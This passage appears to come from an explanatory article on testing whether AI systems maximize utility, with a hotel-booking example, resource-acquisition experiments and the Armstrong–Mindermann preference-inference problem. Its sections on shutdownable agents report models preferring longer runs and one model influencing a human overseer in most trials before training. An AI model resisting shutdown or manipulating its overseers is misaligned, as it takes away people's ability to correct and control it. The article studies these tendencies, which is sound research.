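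The result to report is the difference between conditions. If a model buys the hour in 90 percent of trials when it helps and 85 percent when it doesn't, most of the buying doesn't depend on whether the hour helps. A test that included only the first condition would have found a 90 percent rate of resource acquisition. With 200 trials in each condition, the gap of 5 percentage points could easily be chance.

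A single task can show that a model acquires a resource as a means, but instrumental convergence is a claim about many goals. The researcher should repeat the test with unrelated tasks, such as proving theorems or planning a garden, and include some that the model can complete perfectly without the resource. The four-ending example could serve as one of these tasks, with new rewards for each trial. The prompts shouldn't tell the model to get the highest score by any means, since it might then acquire resources just to follow that instruction.

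Two experiments on language models come close to this design. In the block-building study by Everitt and colleagues, extra measurements were a useful resource, but the models took fewer than their abilities allowed. This counts against the idea that a capable system will gather whatever helps, at least for those models in early 2025. In the maze experiment by Arghal and colleagues, the key was a useless resource because there was no door to open. Adding a locked door to the same maze, with the key in the same place, would show how much more often the model takes the key when a door requires it.

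## Putting the checks together in one test

Suppose a company wants to know whether its hotel-booking assistant maximizes expected utility. It can make a maximizer, a satisficer, an agent with incomplete preferences and a context-dependent chooser compete to predict the same bookings, in six steps:

1. Fix the claim and the variables. The claim might be that one utility function over price, location and comfort covers all the assistant's bookings. List position, wording and the assistant's own output stay out of the function.
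2. Write every account as a model that gives each option a probability.
3. Give the models similar freedom to fit the data and the same allowance for errors.
4. Run the procedure on agents with a known decision rule. If it calls a satisficer a maximizer, repair it.
5. Publish what each possible result would mean.
6. Fit the models to some conversations and compare their predictions on others, in which the order, the options, the context or the incentives have changed.

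### Models that can lose

For a list of hotels, the four accounts could take these forms:

- The maximizer chooses hotel x with a probability proportional to exp(u(x)), where u is a single fitted utility function.
- The satisficer takes the first hotel on the list that reaches a fitted threshold.
- The agent with incomplete preferences has several utility functions. It rules out any hotel that another hotel beats on all of them, then picks at random from the rest.
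- The context-dependent chooser works like the maximizer, except that the weights on price, location and comfort depend on a context that the researcher has named in advance.

As written, the satisficer gives probability zero to every hotel but one, so a single slip by the assistant would refute it. The maximizer's formula already tolerates slips. To make the contest fair, the researcher can give every model a lapse rate ε, the probability that it ignores its rule and picks any of the n options at random:

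P(x) = (1 − ε) × P_rule(x) + ε/n

The models should also have about the same number of adjustable parameters. A context-dependent chooser with twenty contexts will fit old bookings better than a maximizer with one utility function, regardless of what produced the bookings. Scoring the models only on new bookings removes much of this advantage, because a model that has fitted chance patterns in the old data will predict the new data badly.

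### Estimating preferences and errors together

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, from October 2026, has a more detailed error model. Three language models played three games, including one about contributing to a public good, with a scripted partner. The fitted utility function weighs the language model's own payoff, the partner's payoff, the gap between them and the effect on the environment. Five more parameters describe how choices depart from perfect maximization: how reliably the language model picks better actions, how much it discounts the future, how often it looks only one round ahead, whether it tends to repeat its last action, and how often it lapses.

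The researchers gave the models 23 personas with specified priorities and tested predictions on held-out scenarios. Fitting preferences and errors together predicted better than fitting only the errors with preferences fixed at the intended values, and better than fitting only the preferences and assuming nearly perfect planning. Parameters fitted to one game usually predicted the chosen action in another at least as accurately as an ideal planner with the intended preferences did.

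Some of the gains in log-likelihood are less impressive than they look. The ideal planner assigns almost no probability to any action but its top-ranked one, so it incurs a huge penalty whenever the model does something else. The paper acknowledges this and also reports accuracy and other scores that depend less on this penalty.

For a test of maximization, the larger problem is that the main comparisons are all between utility models, and none includes a satisficing model. The prior assumptions also favour far-sighted, consistent maximization unless the choices provide evidence against it. This is reasonable for estimating preferences, but it would bias a comparison between maximization and its rivals.

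Personas that were supposed to care only about the environment had an average fitted environmental weight of 0.88 in one game and 0.99 in another, but 0.42 in a game about managing a shared resource. They may have responded to different considerations in different games, or the utility function may describe the shared-resource game badly. This result would be worth testing against a context-dependent chooser.

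### What each account predicts

The table lists the predictions for the changes in the last step, assuming that the system understands each change. The researcher should check that assumption separately.

| Account | Same options in a new order | One of two evenly chosen options improves slightly | Same facts in a different context | Extra reward for a later option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | Same choice, apart from ties | Chooses the improved option | Same choice, apart from ties | Switches if the reward is large enough |
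| Satisficer with a fixed standard | Takes whichever acceptable option comes first | No change if both were acceptable | No change | No change if an earlier option is acceptable |
| Agent with incomplete preferences | May change, but only between unranked options | May still choose either | May change, but only between unranked options | Switches reliably only if all its utility functions favour the rewarded option |
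| Context-dependent chooser | Changes if order affects which consideration is active | Chooses the improved option where that improvement counts | Changes if the new context activates another consideration | Responds only in contexts where the reward counts |

No column separates all four accounts. To rule out a maximizer with search costs, the researcher would also have to lower those costs.

### A small model comparison

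The following numbers are invented. Every list contains a grim hotel, a plain one and a grand one, in random order. In 200 held-out bookings, the assistant chooses the first hotel that isn't grim 160 times, the other hotel that isn't grim 20 times, and the grim one 20 times. The plain and grand hotels get 90 bookings each. The bookings used for fitting have the same proportions, and the assistant chooses the same way whether the user mentions work or a holiday.

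Log loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability a model gave to the option the assistant chose. A lower log loss means better predictions.

| Model | Probabilities it gives | Held-out log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.33 for each hotel | 1.099 |
| Maximizer | 0.45 plain, 0.45 grand, 0.10 grim | 0.949 |
| Agent with incomplete preferences | The same | 0.949 |
| Context-dependent chooser (work or holiday) | The same in both contexts | 0.949 |
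| Satisficer | 0.80 for the first acceptable hotel, 0.10 for each other | 0.639 |

The maximizer beats random choice by 0.150 per booking, which is also its MEG score with fitted utilities. Over twenty bookings, that difference typically produces odds of about 20 to 1. But the satisficer beats the maximizer by 0.310 per booking, which produces odds of nearly 500 to 1 over the same twenty bookings. Both models have two fitted parameters (a threshold and a lapse rate for the satisficer, two utility differences for the maximizer), so extra flexibility doesn't explain the satisficer's better fit.

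A defender could narrow the gap by adding a bonus for list position to the utility function, but the company excluded list position in the first step. The three models remain tied at 0.949 because nothing in these bookings distinguishes them. A slightly better plain hotel would help separate the maximizer from the agent with incomplete preferences.

Before seeing any held-out bookings, the company might announce that it will keep the maximizer claim only if the maximizer beats every rival by at least 0.05 per booking under each change for which their predictions differ. A smaller difference would count as a tie. The company should also test a flexible model, such as a neural network trained on the same bookings. If that model predicts far better than all four accounts, then none of them, including the best, describes the assistant well.

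*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* keeps all repetitions of a scenario on the same side of the split between fitting and testing, and resamples whole scenarios when estimating uncertainty in the games, so that repeated answers don't count as independent evidence. The company can do the same with conversations.

### Agents trained to lack a preference

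A program that satisfices or maximizes is easy to write and can be used to calibrate the test. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, provide something closer to a trained system with incomplete preferences. To get agents that would not resist being shut down, they trained them to have no preference about how long they run, while still preferring to do well in whatever time they have.

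Their agents collected coins in a small grid. Pressing a button doubled the time before shutdown from four steps to eight. The agents played the same grid many times in a series, and on the i-th run the reward for a coin of value c was:

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here N is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect at that length. They set λ to 0.9. If an agent has chosen the short run twice, its third run earns 0.9 times the usual reward if short and 1.11 times if long. The agent cannot remember its earlier runs, so it does best by choosing a length at random each time and then collecting as much as it can.

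Thornley and colleagues used entropy to measure how randomly agents chose between lengths, with 1 for a 50–50 split and 0 for a certain choice. Their agents averaged 0.99, compared with 0.20 for agents with an ordinary reward. Their agents collected 90 percent of the coins available at the chosen length, compared with 94 percent for the ordinary-reward agents. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that this second score is relative to the chosen length, so it doesn't measure total coins.

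Thornley and colleagues define lacking a preference as choosing at random, which an indifferent agent would also do. They varied the value of one coin from 0.01 to 100 while the other stayed at 1, and found entropy above 0.5 for values from 0.1 to 10. But they trained new agents for each value, whereas a small-improvement test has to change the coin's value for an agent that has finished training.

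In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) came closer by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta. Each test prompt described two coins with new values. The model could reach the less valuable coin without pressing the button, or either coin after pressing it. In 436 of 1,000 prompts, it pressed the button and took the more valuable coin. In the other 564, it took the less valuable coin without pressing the button.

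The average entropy was 0.966, so at most about one prompt in eight had a split more lopsided than 80–20. The better coin was worth 1 to 25 more than the other, so increasing its value evidently did not sway most choices. A utility function over coins and running time cannot reproduce this pattern, because it would have to assign the same utility to a coin worth 30 without the button as to coins worth 40 and 55 with it, even though the model always takes the more valuable coin once it has pressed the button.

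But a utility function over the *share* of available coins would fit perfectly. The best short run and the best long run would both have a utility of 1, and the maximizer would break the tie at random. This function makes an option's value depend on what else is available, as it does for the party guest who won't take the last apple. The known-answer agents therefore test the first step of the procedure as well as the fitting. If the researcher lets the utility function depend on the whole menu, an agent trained to have incomplete preferences will pass as a maximizer.

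The team's later write-up, *Towards shutdownable agents*, tests whether the training carries over to gambles. Suppose a model has even chances of a short run worth 10 points and a long run worth 30, for an average of 20. It can raise the chance of the long run to 90 percent, but this lowers the values of the runs to 9 and 28 points. The average rises to 26.1, so a maximizer of points would make the change, while an agent that never accepts fewer points at each run length to change how long it is likely to run would refuse.

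Training reduced the average probability of accepting such offers from 0.62 to 0.30 for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. These results are more convincing than those of an earlier test, in which training lowered the rate at which Llama-3.2-3B influenced a human overseer from 91 to 47 percent, because a model that had merely learned to pick at random between two options would also end up near 50 percent.

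Any trained agent needs its own control tests before it can serve as a standard for calibration. Qwen correctly favoured changing its running time when doing so also improved its score at each length. Llama had become reluctant even then, so it may have learned partly to leave shutdown alone. A researcher who used Llama as a known case of incomplete preferences would be wrong about some of its choices.

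### What behaviour cannot settle

Even a complete record of behaviour leaves a problem that no model comparison can remove. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour. They were interested in how an AI could learn what people want by watching them, given that people make systematic mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and many pairs produce the same one. Three of them are always available:

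- A planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward, with Shah's reward of 1 for whatever the agent in fact does and 0 for anything else.
- A planner that picks the action with the *lowest* reward, with all those rewards reversed.
- A planner that ignores rewards and simply follows π, with a reward of zero for everything.

Watching the agent in more situations doesn't help, because all three pairs reproduce everything it would ever do. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the usual remedy, preferring the simplest explanation, doesn't help either when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program that produces the explanation.

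Suppose the sensible account of an agent is a 1,000-bit program that outputs the agent's policy. A short addition, of perhaps 50 bits, can then describe that policy as the output of a planner that ignores rewards. This empty account therefore takes at most 1,050 bits, and may take far fewer. Reversing both the planner and the rewards also adds only a few bits, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish an agent that pursues a goal from one that has the opposite goal but always acts against it.

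Armstrong and Mindermann further argue that the sensible account of a human is much longer than the empty ones because it has to specify every bias in detail. It would have to include, for example, that irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This claim about length is a conjecture and may not hold for simple machines. Even if it doesn't, the empty accounts would still be about as short as the sensible one, so we couldn't use simplicity to choose between them.

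In the hotel example, the satisficer and maximizer models predicted different bookings, so the result does not affect the comparison between them. The result does mean that a win for the maximizer would depend on the utility functions and error rules the company had allowed.

### Assumptions and evidence that could break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what agents tend to want or how they tend to go wrong. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) uses a weak one, that an agent chooses its preferred option more than half the time. This rules out the planner that always chooses the option it least prefers. It also rules out a reward of zero for everything, unless the agent splits its choices evenly. It doesn't rule out a reward for doing whatever the agent does, but the first step of the procedure already excludes that.

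People seem to share many such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. But in 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. It is also unclear whether assumptions that work for people suit language models. Researchers should therefore state their assumptions and check whether the verdict changes under reasonable alternatives.

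Evidence from inside the system could help if the accounts include claims about how it works. Suppose a researcher finds where the booking assistant represents a hotel's comfort and gradually raises the value for the second hotel on the list. The assistant should switch once the second hotel looks better than the first if it compares hotels, but not if it takes the first acceptable one. The same edits could also show whether it has a store of fixed responses that don't depend on comfort.

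Using internal evidence also requires an assumption about which internal quantity counts as a preference. That assumption is easier to defend when the quantity predicts the effects of edits the researcher has not yet made.

### Whether prediction is enough

An instrumentalist, who follows Dennett in treating goals as tools for prediction, can reply that if two accounts agree about everything a system would do, including what it would do when offered money or power, there is no further question of which is right. On this view, both accounts predict the same dangers, and appealing to what the system "really wants" would explain nothing more.

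This reply is good when the only aim is to forecast an unchanged system. But researchers never see everything a system would do. Two accounts that give the same predictions for every recorded booking may give different predictions for the first booking in an unfamiliar city.

The difference also matters when people intend to change the system or act on its behalf. An assistant that books cheap hotels may want cheap hotels and plan well, or it may want expensive hotels and always choose the opposite of what it wants. Both accounts predict the same bookings today. If developers replaced the planner with a better one and left the goal alone, the assistant would book cheap hotels on the first account and expensive ones on the second. Armstrong and Mindermann had a similar worry about an AI that infers a person's goals from behaviour and then pursues them more competently than the person can.

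An instrumentalist must also accept whichever account predicts best. In the invented example, that is the satisficer account, so the instrumentalist should expect the assistant to keep booking the first acceptable hotel, even when a better one is further down the list.
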